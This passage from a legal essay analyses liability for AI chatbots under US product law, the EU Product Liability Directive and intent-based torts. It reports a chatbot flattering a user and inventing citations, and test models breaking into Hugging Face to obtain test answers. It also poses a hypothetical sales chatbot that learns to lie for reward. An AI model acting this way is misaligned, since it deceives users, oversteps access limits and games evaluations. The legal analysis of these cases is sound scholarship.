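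A well-designed product can still be defective because of a **failure to warn**, if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a risk that the seller knew about or could have discovered. A line at the bottom of the screen saying that the chatbot can make mistakes is a weak warning. A notice telling people on blood thinners to ask a pharmacist before taking any painkiller would have been far more useful. The woman would have to show that a better warning would have changed what she did, which is hard if she ignored the one she had. A company also generally can't rely on a warning when it could reasonably have removed the danger.

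Suppose the company had advertised that its chatbot "understands your medicines". The risk-utility test would hardly change, since the advertisement doesn't change the cost of a checker. But the advertisement would raise ordinary consumers' expectations and undercut the line about mistakes. In some American states, it would also give the woman another claim. A seller who misstates an important fact about a product to the public can be liable for physical harm to someone who reasonably relied on the statement, even if the seller believed it.

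For that claim, a court would have to decide what "understands" means by considering what an ordinary patient took from the advertisement. Patients would expect the chatbot to get questions about medicines right, including questions in their own words. This is functional understanding, and an expert can test for it. Few patients would read the advertisement as a statement about consciousness, and it would be just as misleading if philosophers established that the chatbot consciously grasped what a bleed is. The company's best defence would be that the phrase was ordinary sales talk, too vague for anyone to rely on. A court might accept that for a "smart" toaster, but it is less convincing when the boast is about the one thing patients use the product for.

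| Test | What the claimant must show | The blood-thinner example | If the company advertised that the chatbot "understands your medicines" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect | Good for the woman, unless users expect such errors | Better for her |
| Risk-utility | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk (in California, the company must justify its design) | Depends on tests of a checker or of rewritten questions | Little change |
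| Failure to warn | A reasonable warning would have reduced the risk | Depends on the wording and on whether she would have followed it | Better for her, because the boast weakens the warning |

### Product, service or information

All of this assumes the woman is complaining about a product. Strict product liability does not cover services, such as a pharmacist's advice, and American courts have generally refused to apply it to information.

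The leading case on product liability for information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it. A federal appeals court held that the physical book was a product but the ideas in it were not. The judges worried that strict liability would deter authors and publishers from sharing ideas. They also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its authors are right.

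The mushroom hunters had a good counterexample in aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products when they held the makers liable after plane crashes. The judges answered that a chart is a highly technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use a compass. They also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

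The woman's chatbot resembles both an encyclopedia and a pilot's chart. It gave her sentences about drugs, as an encyclopedia would. But she described her own situation and got an answer to act on, which is closer to how a pilot uses a chart than to reading about pharmacology. The worry that liability would frighten authors is also weaker when no author wrote the sentence. The chart seems the better comparison, although a newspaper's advice columnist also answers individual readers, and nobody thinks the column is a product like a compass.

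The most important American ruling on a chatbot so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made the app, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage a judge has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about what caused Setzer's death.

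Conway held that the app was a product as far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not as far as they concerned ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on a Florida case about the Lyft app, which had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. Garcia objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters behave like humans. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects.

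The complaint about human-like characters concerns the user's understanding, not the machine's. Garcia alleged that the design led her son to read too much meaning into the text. A claimant can therefore treat the *appearance* of understanding as a dangerous feature. She has to prove only that the design made people trust the chatbot more than was safe, not that the chatbot lacked real understanding.

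*Garcia* supports the woman's claim less than it first seems to. Her injury came from one false sentence, which looks like an idea within the app. Her lawyers would have to argue that the real defect was the missing interaction check. That is reasonable, but almost any bad content can be described as a missing filter. By the same reasoning, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had a design defect because nobody at Putnam checked it. To follow *Winter* and still allow her claim, a court would need a reason to treat software that composes an answer for one user differently from a book. Conway did not have to give one in *Garcia*.

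Character Technologies also argued that the chatbot's output was speech, which its users had a constitutional right to receive. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. Conway cited a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in a 2024 Supreme Court case about whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform leaves it to an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful.

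This is probably the easiest way for an argument about machine minds to enter a product case. A company might say its chatbot expresses ideas, and a claimant might reply that nothing can express an idea it doesn't grasp. But Barrett's question was whether a human had chosen the message. And if the right belongs to the people who read the output, it may not depend on any speaker's mind.

Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court will review Conway's reasoning. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court had dismissed the case and given the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause. The filings disclosed no terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026), and the companies also agreed to settle suits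 by families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

Part of the ruling could matter to any company that supplies models to others. Conway let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and taken a substantial part in building Google's models into it. If the health chatbot ran on another company's model, the woman could try the same argument against that company.

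Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending an approach based on function and design from social media to AI. But in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California case about addictive social media, the judge threw out the product claims before trial. SCOCAblog reports that the judge considered the platforms services because nobody can touch them, and thought neither design test would work because everyone uses social media differently. Applying product law would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026) reported that TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users.

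So the claimants in *K.G.M.* won without product liability law. But in *Neville v. Snap*, a case about teenagers who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, another California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and allowed similar product claims to continue.

An essay on SCOCAblog sides with the second judge, arguing that a personalised feed is only the output, while the product is the underlying software, which is the same for everyone. That argument works well for features such as endless scrolling, but less well for the woman, because the output is what hurt her. The essay also argues that a product replaces human judgement with an engineered system, and gives an AI medical app as an example. A company could respond that its chatbot exercises its own judgement, so its advice is a service. But Traynor's reasons were about mass production and customers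 who cannot check what they are getting, and they would apply equally to a chatbot that understood medicine perfectly but was wrong once.

### The suits against OpenAI and Google

A larger test may come in San Francisco. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over, and barred further disputes in the meantime about whether the claims were legally sound. Despite the name of the cases, the order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

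The claimants who asked for coordination allege that ChatGPT made people psychologically dependent on it. They blame design features such as its memory for intimate details, its imitation of human empathy and its "heightened sycophancy", meaning a tendency to agree with users and flatter them. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over a teenager's suicide (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI answered that the boy's own misuse of the platform had caused his actions (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the claimants, filed three more suits in October 2026 and expects them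 to join the group.

One of the twelve cases has a related case in federal court. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both suits include product and negligence claims, but the state case is about her death and the federal one is about his, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains. The federal complaint alleges that ChatGPT assured Soelberg he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

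OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the related one in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether the chatbot encouraged harm to others is not necessarily the same issue as whether it encouraged self-harm. He was deciding whether two courts could hear related cases at once, and did not rule on whether ChatGPT was a product or defective.

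Google has made the most direct challenge to applying product law at all. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide, sued the company over its Gemini chatbot in March 2026. In May, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has likewise told a Florida court that ChatGPT cannot be a product, in suits over a 2025 university shooting described in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

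Google's argument reflects a real difficulty. National Law Review points out that a particular output is not directly linked to any particular piece of programming, so it is hard to say what the company should have designed differently. It quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative system chooses certain words over others.

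But a claimant doesn't need to know why. A drug can be defective because of a side effect that no chemist can explain, if the evidence shows that the drug causes it. The woman's expert can treat one version of the chatbot as the product and compare how often it gives dangerous answers with and without a checker. Variation in the answers doesn't prevent this, because the expert can measure it. Google's point is stronger when a company has replaced or deleted the version a customer used, because there is nothing left to test. That seems a better reason to make companies keep old versions than to exempt them.

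Courts may soon have to decide these points for drug advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. They also allege that it practised medicine without a licence.

### The European directive

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American judges are still arguing about. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly defines software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, so a company would gain little by calling its chatbot a service.

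The dispute about information is not fully settled. According to the preamble, information is not a product, and liability does not extend to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had already decided a case much like *Winter* under the old 1985 directive, *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a severe skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the product was the printed paper and the advice was not part of it. A health chatbot is different because its purpose is to produce answers. That should be enough to bring the woman's claim within the directive, but a defendant will certainly cite *KRONE-Verlag* against it.

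A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The preamble describes this as an objective analysis of what the public at large is entitled to expect, so the woman's private hopes and the company's beliefs do not settle it. Nor can the company defend itself just by saying that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, because people can be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect. The court considers the needs of the product's intended users and how the company presented the product, including any boast that it understands medicines. The woman does not have to propose an alternative design. Under the preamble, the company cannot escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect.

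The court must consider how a system's ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This largely answers Huberman's worry that nobody would have to pay when a machine does something unforeseeable. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but not if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

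Updates and continued learning can also affect which directive applies. Under the preamble, a system that is substantially changed in either way counts as newly released on the date of the change. A chatbot released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a substantial update in 2027.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if she proves an obvious malfunction during normal use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the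 damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. A serious bleed after advice to combine warfarin and ibuprofen would probably qualify.

Another presumption seems designed for AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. Under the preamble, she does not have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics to prove this difficulty, so she could win without an expert examining the model's internal workings. The company can rebut all of these presumptions, for example with evidence that she had decided to take the ibuprofen before she asked.

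The company could also rely on a **state-of-the-art defence**. It escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge, at the time of release or while the product was still under its control, was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. Member states can exclude the defence in some circumstances. The defence might succeed for a failure that no researcher had ever seen, but not for the warfarin answer, which anybody could have discovered by asking the chatbot the question as a patient would.

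In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had led to what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that the EU's legislators were unlikely to agree on it. The withdrawal matters most for claims against organizations that use AI systems made by others. A company that sells a chatbot under its own name counts as its manufacturer, but a clinic that openly uses someone else's chatbot generally does not. A patient suing the clinic still has to prove fault under national law, without the proposed presumptions.

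## Claims that require knowledge or intent

Some claims fail unless the claimant proves what the defendant knew or meant to do. Someone who passes on a lie in good faith hasn't committed deceit, and someone who has never heard of a contract isn't liable for persuading a person to break it. When a chatbot produced the words at issue, the court has to decide whose knowledge to look for. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a case before a federal court in Chicago, the claimant points first to the chatbot's knowledge.

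### An insurer, a settlement and ChatGPT

Graciela Dela Torre had long-term disability cover through her employer's group policy with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. In 2019 she claimed for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and Nippon paid her until November 2021, when it decided that she was no longer disabled. She sued, and in January 2024 they settled, with Dela Torre giving up every claim connected with the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed her case "with prejudice", so she could not bring it again.

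A year later she had second thoughts. According to Nippon Life (2026), her lawyer told her nobody could reopen the case, and she uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT said he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. The judge refused in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

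Nippon says she then filed 21 more motions in the closed case, along with a subpoena and eight notices and statements. She also added Nippon to a second lawsuit, against two other companies, where she filed 44 motions and similar papers, plus 14 requests for the judge to accept facts without proof. Nippon says she used ChatGPT for all of these filings. One cited a 2013 decision that does not exist, and when someone asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT gave the same false citation and a summary. Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000.

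Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 and made three claims. The main one is tortious interference with a contract. Under Illinois law, Nippon has to prove that it had a valid contract, that OpenAI knew about it, that OpenAI intentionally and unjustifiably induced Dela Torre to break it, that she broke it as a result, and that Nippon lost money.

Nippon also claims **abuse of process**, which means using court procedures for an improper purpose. It attributes that purpose to Dela Torre, who it says acted out of anger and revenge. It accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting her, and says this liability extends to people who knowingly took part in the unlawful acts, or who advised or consented to them.

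The remaining claim, **unlicensed practice of law**, has no such mental element. The Illinois statute forbids any "person" to practise law without a licence. Nippon points out that ChatGPT has passed the bar exam with a score of 297 but that no state has licensed it. Daily Journal explains that because ChatGPT is not a person, Nippon aims the claim at OpenAI as its developer and operator. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that another Illinois statute, passed in 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services. That statute looks like a better fit, but Nippon did not use it.

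Nippon wants its $300,000 back and another $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from giving Dela Torre legal help and from practising law in Illinois.

Nippon argues that OpenAI knew about the settlement agreement because Dela Torre told ChatGPT about it and its terms. In Nippon's view, "ChatGPT was therefore aware of the existence of the Agreement", and so OpenAI was too. To show intent, Nippon argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, so ChatGPT deliberately gave Dela Torre the kind of help that would lead her to break the agreement and keep chatting.

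If "aware" refers to functional understanding, the first step is plausible, since ChatGPT could hardly have drafted a motion attacking the settlement without using what Dela Torre had said about it. The second step is much weaker. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but the American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law, a summary that judges often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of the people who use it, not as an agent. What Dela Torre typed was on OpenAI's servers, but a company's servers also hold emails that nobody has opened. A company that should have read such an email can reasonably be called careless, but that is a poor reason to say it intended what followed.

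### OpenAI's answer

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. Its lawyers told the court that ChatGPT, as a tool and not a person, has no knowledge of the law and no legal skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. They described ChatGPT as a system that finds patterns in the user's text and predicts the most appropriate sequence of words, and argued that such a system cannot have the knowledge or intent these claims require. They took that description almost word for word from Nippon's complaint, so the two sides agree about how ChatGPT works but disagree about what follows from it.

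OpenAI's argument may be right about genuine understanding, but it doesn't rule out functional understanding. Saying that a model only predicts words describes what it produces, but leaves open what it has to represent in order to predict well. The Othello model described earlier was also just a predictor, and it had learned to keep track of the board.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting to have it both ways, because the same filing praises ChatGPT as a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". The two statements are compatible with regard to knowledge, since a good legal handbook helps people without knowing anything. But if skill means performance, it is harder to deny that a system that drafts motions and passes the bar exam uses legal skill.

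The argument could also backfire in a negligence case. If the company told a court that its health chatbot had no medical knowledge or skill, the company might defeat a claim that the chatbot had lied. But in the woman's negligence claim, her lawyers would read the same statement to the jury and ask why the company had let the chatbot advise people on warfarin.

According to Kalish, Nippon responded to the motion by shifting its focus from ChatGPT to OpenAI. It now argues that OpenAI showed an intent to interfere through the way it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. This is the right focus, since OpenAI is the defendant and a court can investigate what its people knew and intended. But the facts offer little support for either argument. Nippon's complaint mentions automated safety systems and human reviewers, but it does not allege that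 any reviewer read these chats. And an engineer who trains a model to hold people's attention does not thereby intend anything about an Illinois settlement he has never heard of.

Nippon also cites Gervais and Nay for the view that AI agents behave in ways the law associates with intent, such as persisting and adapting. OpenAI replies that persistence is not enough and that the AI must have *desired* the outcome. OpenAI's test is too narrow, because knowing that a result is substantially certain can also count as intent.

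Nippon's evidence includes something OpenAI published about its own models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on their task, wrote that they had inferred where the answers might be, and began its next sentence with "Knowing this". Nippon told the court that this account contradicts OpenAI's portrayal of its models as mere word predictors.

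OpenAI's account of the incident weakens the argument that language models by their nature cannot know anything, but it is almost useless as evidence about Dela Torre's chats. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype working on a long technical task, whereas Dela Torre began asking ChatGPT for legal help in January 2025. OpenAI's staff may also have taken the intentional stance because it was the quickest way to explain the incident, without meaning to admit anything about knowledge in the legal sense.

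The case was still pending when Kalish described it on 9 October 2026. As in *Garcia*, the judge must assume for now that the alleged facts are true, so letting the case continue would not establish that ChatGPT knew anything. The judge need not accept a legal conclusion that Nippon has worded as a fact, and "ChatGPT was aware" may well be such a conclusion.

Nippon could also lose the interference claim for a reason unrelated to machine minds. Nippon itself says that Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer about reopening the settlement on 3 January 2025, four days before she turned to ChatGPT. That makes it hard to show that ChatGPT induced her to reopen it, although Nippon can argue that ChatGPT strengthened her resolve and gave her the means. Another obstacle is that, under the Restatement of tort law, a person who gives honest advice to someone who asked for it does not improperly interfere with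 a contract. It is unclear what would make a chatbot's advice "honest", so this defence raises the question of understanding again.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about a badly designed product. A product claim would avoid these questions about knowledge. But product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property, and Nippon's loss was the money it spent on lawyers. Negligence law also usually bars claims by strangers who have suffered only financial loss. Nippon probably had to allege knowledge and intent because few other claims were available.

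### Whose knowledge counts

Courts faced a simpler version of this problem when people began trading through software. The leading decision is *Quoine v. B2C2*, from Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program that set prices automatically. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut off the market data that kept the exchange's order book full. B2C2's program was designed to fall back on extreme prices when it lacked data, and it sold ether at about 10 bitcoin each when the market price was about 0.04. The buyers were other customers whose positions the exchange's software was closing automatically. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

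Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. But no human at B2C2 had been watching the trades. The majority held that where a program always does the same thing with the same inputs, the court should ask whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that anyone accepting those prices would be making a mistake, and whether he meant to take advantage of it. The court should consider his state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. B2C2's programmer had chosen the prices as a precaution against missing data, so B2C2 won on the contract.

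In his dissent, Lord Mance asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He had no doubt that such a trader would have seen a serious mistake. His approach does not require anyone to have been thinking about the trades when they happened.

The majority's rule fits a program whose author chose the prices, but it fits ChatGPT poorly because nobody at OpenAI wrote the reply about gaslighting or chose the rule that produced it. The trial judge in *Quoine* anticipated this problem and expressly left open the case of a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. If a court applied the rule to ChatGPT, the defendant would nearly always win, because a developer rarely has any particular conversation in mind.

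Nippon's best authority for looking at the programmer's knowledge is *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, a 2010 American appeals decision about software that played the game *World of Warcraft* for its owner. The software's maker knew that Blizzard's contract with players banned such programs and kept selling his. Nippon needs evidence of that kind of knowledge and does not have it. Even in *MDY*, the appeals court sent the interference claim back for trial instead of upholding the finding of interference.

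Another option is to combine what a company's employees know and treat the company as knowing all of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report such withdrawals and did not. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second employee another part and a third the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction because large companies divide up their work and could otherwise avoid knowing things by keeping information divided among employees.

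This idea, known as **collective knowledge**, could help the woman in the blood-thinner example. Suppose the company's medical adviser knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. A tester knows that the chatbot sometimes approves the combination, but has no medical training and doesn't recognize the danger. Together they know enough to conclude that the chatbot gives patients dangerous advice, though neither knows this alone.

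But it is harder to combine people's intentions than the facts they know. Nobody at the company has decided to mislead a patient, and combining innocent states of mind doesn't create an intent to mislead. Other American courts have resisted the collective knowledge doctrine for this reason. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims by combining what different employees knew. In *Bank of New England*, prosecutors also had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully, and the appeals court relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. Collective knowledge works best for showing that a company had the information it needed to act, which is usually a question about negligence.

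A court could look at the deployer instead. A clinic that offers a chatbot may know less than the developer about how the model works but more about its own patients. It may also have put its intentions in writing. If the clinic sold its own brand of painkiller and instructed the chatbot to tell everyone the painkiller was safe, the clinic would have deceived the woman as surely as if it had sent her a letter, whether or not the chatbot understood what it was saying.

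OpenAI argues that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). Dela Torre knew about her settlement, and Nippon could claim against her for breaking it. Suing the user makes sense when the user sets out to harm somebody else, but it doesn't help when the person harmed is the one who relied on the chatbot.

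The table shows how each answer applies to Nippon's interference claim and to a deceit claim the woman might bring over the chatbot's statement that ibuprofen was safe for her.

| Whose knowledge counts | Nippon's interference claim | The woman's deceit claim |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's | Fails: nobody who trained the model had the settlement in mind | Fails, unless someone designed the chatbot to give false reassurance |
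| The whole company's | Weak, unless a reviewer read the chats | Possible if staff knew of such answers and let them continue; hard if the court must add up what different people knew |
| The deployer's | The same as above, because OpenAI is also the deployer | Strong if the deployer told the chatbot to reassure people; otherwise weak |
| The user's | Points to Dela Torre, not OpenAI | No help, because she is the victim |
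| The chatbot's, treated as the company's | Meets the requirement of knowledge; intent is still doubtful | Possible, with the exam answer as evidence of a lie |
| Nobody's | Fails | Fails, but she can still claim in negligence or product liability |

Treating the chatbot's knowledge as the company's would have odd results. If the health chatbot's exam answer proves that the company knew the truth, then every mistake about something the chatbot gets right elsewhere looks like fraud. A company could reduce that risk by training its chatbot on less medicine. A court can also ask a human adviser who gives two inconsistent answers which one she believed, but as the discussion of Dennett suggested, that question may have no answer for the chatbot.

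### When no human knew

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025, most clearly shows what happens when a court looks for a human who knew and finds nobody. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he gave it, then invented a complaint accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the real lawsuit. Riehl soon worked out that the accusation was false and never published it.

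Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several grounds. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings he had seen and the documents he already had. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and he had suffered no loss. As a public figure, he also had to prove **actual malice**, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He could not name anyone at OpenAI who knew about the statement. Cason held that OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes was not enough to prove actual malice.

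The judge considered only whether a person knew the accusation was false, and nobody asked whether ChatGPT itself knew. If other courts follow her, public figures will rarely win a claim over a chatbot's first false statement about them. They should have a better chance with later statements once someone has written to the company and explained the error, because a person there then knows about it. Similarly, people at OpenAI have certainly known about Dela Torre's settlement since Nippon sued.

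Nippon sued because ChatGPT supposedly understood too much, but in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the alleged defect is ChatGPT's failure to understand. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people there, including Tiru Chabba. His widow, Vandana Joshi, blames both OpenAI and Phoenix Ikner, the student she names as the gunman. Her *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was about to hurt people, and that ChatGPT either failed to draw that conclusion or was never designed to.

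OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defense would be strong if Joshi had to prove actual knowledge, but her negligent-design and failure-to-warn claims also allege constructive knowledge, meaning what OpenAI *should have known*. For constructive knowledge, it matters little whether any person or program worked out his plan at the time. The court would consider whether a reasonable company would have had a system that did. Joshi suggests some, including software that classifies users' intentions and passes dangerous conversations to human reviewers. The court would also have to consider how many harmless users such a system would report, and decide whether a company owes any duty to a stranger whom one of its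 users attacks.

Actual knowledge also matters to Joshi's request for punitive damages, because she accuses OpenAI of consciously disregarding people's safety. "OpenAI knew this would happen," she said in a statement that Martin reported for the Associated Press. She seems to mean that the company knew somebody would eventually use ChatGPT this way, not that it knew about this gunman.

How much should that kind of knowledge count? In the health chatbot example from the negligence section, the company expects 10 serious bleeds for every 1,000,000 questions in a year. If the bleeds are independent, the chance of a year without any is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. With the first safeguard, which halves the expected bleeds to five, the chance is e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 150. So in either case the company can be more than 99% sure that it will hurt somebody, although the risk from any one question is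 at most 1 in 100,000.

The American Law Institute's Restatement treats substantial certainty as intent only when the defendant is substantially certain of harming a particular person, or someone in a small group in one place. Patients scattered across a country are not such a group, so the company's certainty that some of them will bleed does not amount to intent. Without this limit, every company that makes cars or runs a railway would intend the injuries it expects, however careful it is. The company's knowledge of the statistics still matters a great deal as evidence that it should have bought the safeguard.

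### Treating foreseeable results as intended

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, think courts should stop looking for real intentions in these cases. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they start from the view that today's AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do. If liability depends on intent, a company could then escape it by having a program do what an employee would be liable for. They propose that courts ascribe to a program the intention to bring about the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who design, deploy and use it to objective standards of care, whatever those people had in mind.

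Ascribing intentions in this way resembles how judges handle contract disputes. When two people disagree about what they agreed to, judges usually interpret their words as a reasonable listener would, even if one of them privately meant something else. Lord Mance wanted to do something similar in *Quoine*. Ascribing intentions this way also avoids the argument in *Nippon Life* about whether a text predictor can be aware of a contract.

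But the two parts of the proposal can give opposite results. After the health chatbot's company installs its first safeguard, five people a year still bleed. Their injuries are foreseeable, so under the proposal the chatbot "intended" them. If the company has to answer for the chatbot as it would for an employee, it owes all five damages for an intentional wrong. If the court instead judges the company by an objective standard of care, it owes them nothing, because the next safeguard would have cost more than it was worth. Ascribed intent by itself is therefore harsher than negligence, because even a careful company can foresee some harm.

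In their examples, Ayres and Balkin rely mainly on the standard of care. For defamation, they would have courts consider whether the company took reasonable precautions against false statements. For copyright, they suggest protecting companies that take enough steps to prevent infringement. Applied this way, their proposal turns intentional torts into something very close to negligence.

People with physical injuries lose little from that. The woman doesn't need to show that anyone meant her to bleed, because negligence law already covers careless injury. Walters would still have lost with the change, because the judge found no proof of carelessness either.

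Replacing the mental element with an objective test does more harm where that element separates a wrong from ordinary conduct. A phone company that advertises a cheaper plan can foresee that some customers will break their contracts with its rivals. A legal charity that explains online how to reopen a settled case can foresee that some readers will try it despite having promised not to. Neither has done anything wrong, and the requirement of knowledge and intent does much to protect them. If foreseeability were enough, Nippon could have a claim against any website that Dela Torre had used. Reasonable care would not be a very good test either, because it is unclear what care a charity should take to protect strangers' contracts.

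Keeping the old rule, however, would leave a gap. A company might train a sales chatbot by rewarding it for every sale, and the chatbot might start telling customers that a worthless warranty covers everything because this increases sales. Nobody at the company asked for this or noticed it. A human salesman who did the same would have committed deceit, and his employer would have to pay. But no human knew that the chatbot's statements were false, so a deceit claim would fail if the court required human knowledge. Ayres and Balkin are right that the company should not be in a better legal position because it replaced the salesman with a chatbot.

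Ramakrishnan's proposed duty deals with this case more neatly, because it covers only behaviour that would be an intentional tort or a crime in a human, and only when the company was careless. The warranty customers would win if the company had never tested its chatbot for lying. The phone company and the charity would not be liable, because a human who did the same would not have committed a tort. The court would still have to decide what to assume about the imaginary human's state of mind, but it could infer that from the conversation and what the system had been told, as it does when a real person denies wrongdoing.

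Nippon would have a harder time under this test than under Ayres and Balkin's. A human adviser who knew about the settlement and drafted the motion because Dela Torre asked for help might have been giving honest advice, even if it was bad, while one who encouraged a hopeless case to keep her coming back would have been dishonest. Nippon's allegation about engagement is therefore the most interesting part of its complaint. Nippon could try to prove that allegation with OpenAI's training records and test results, without asking what ChatGPT was aware of.

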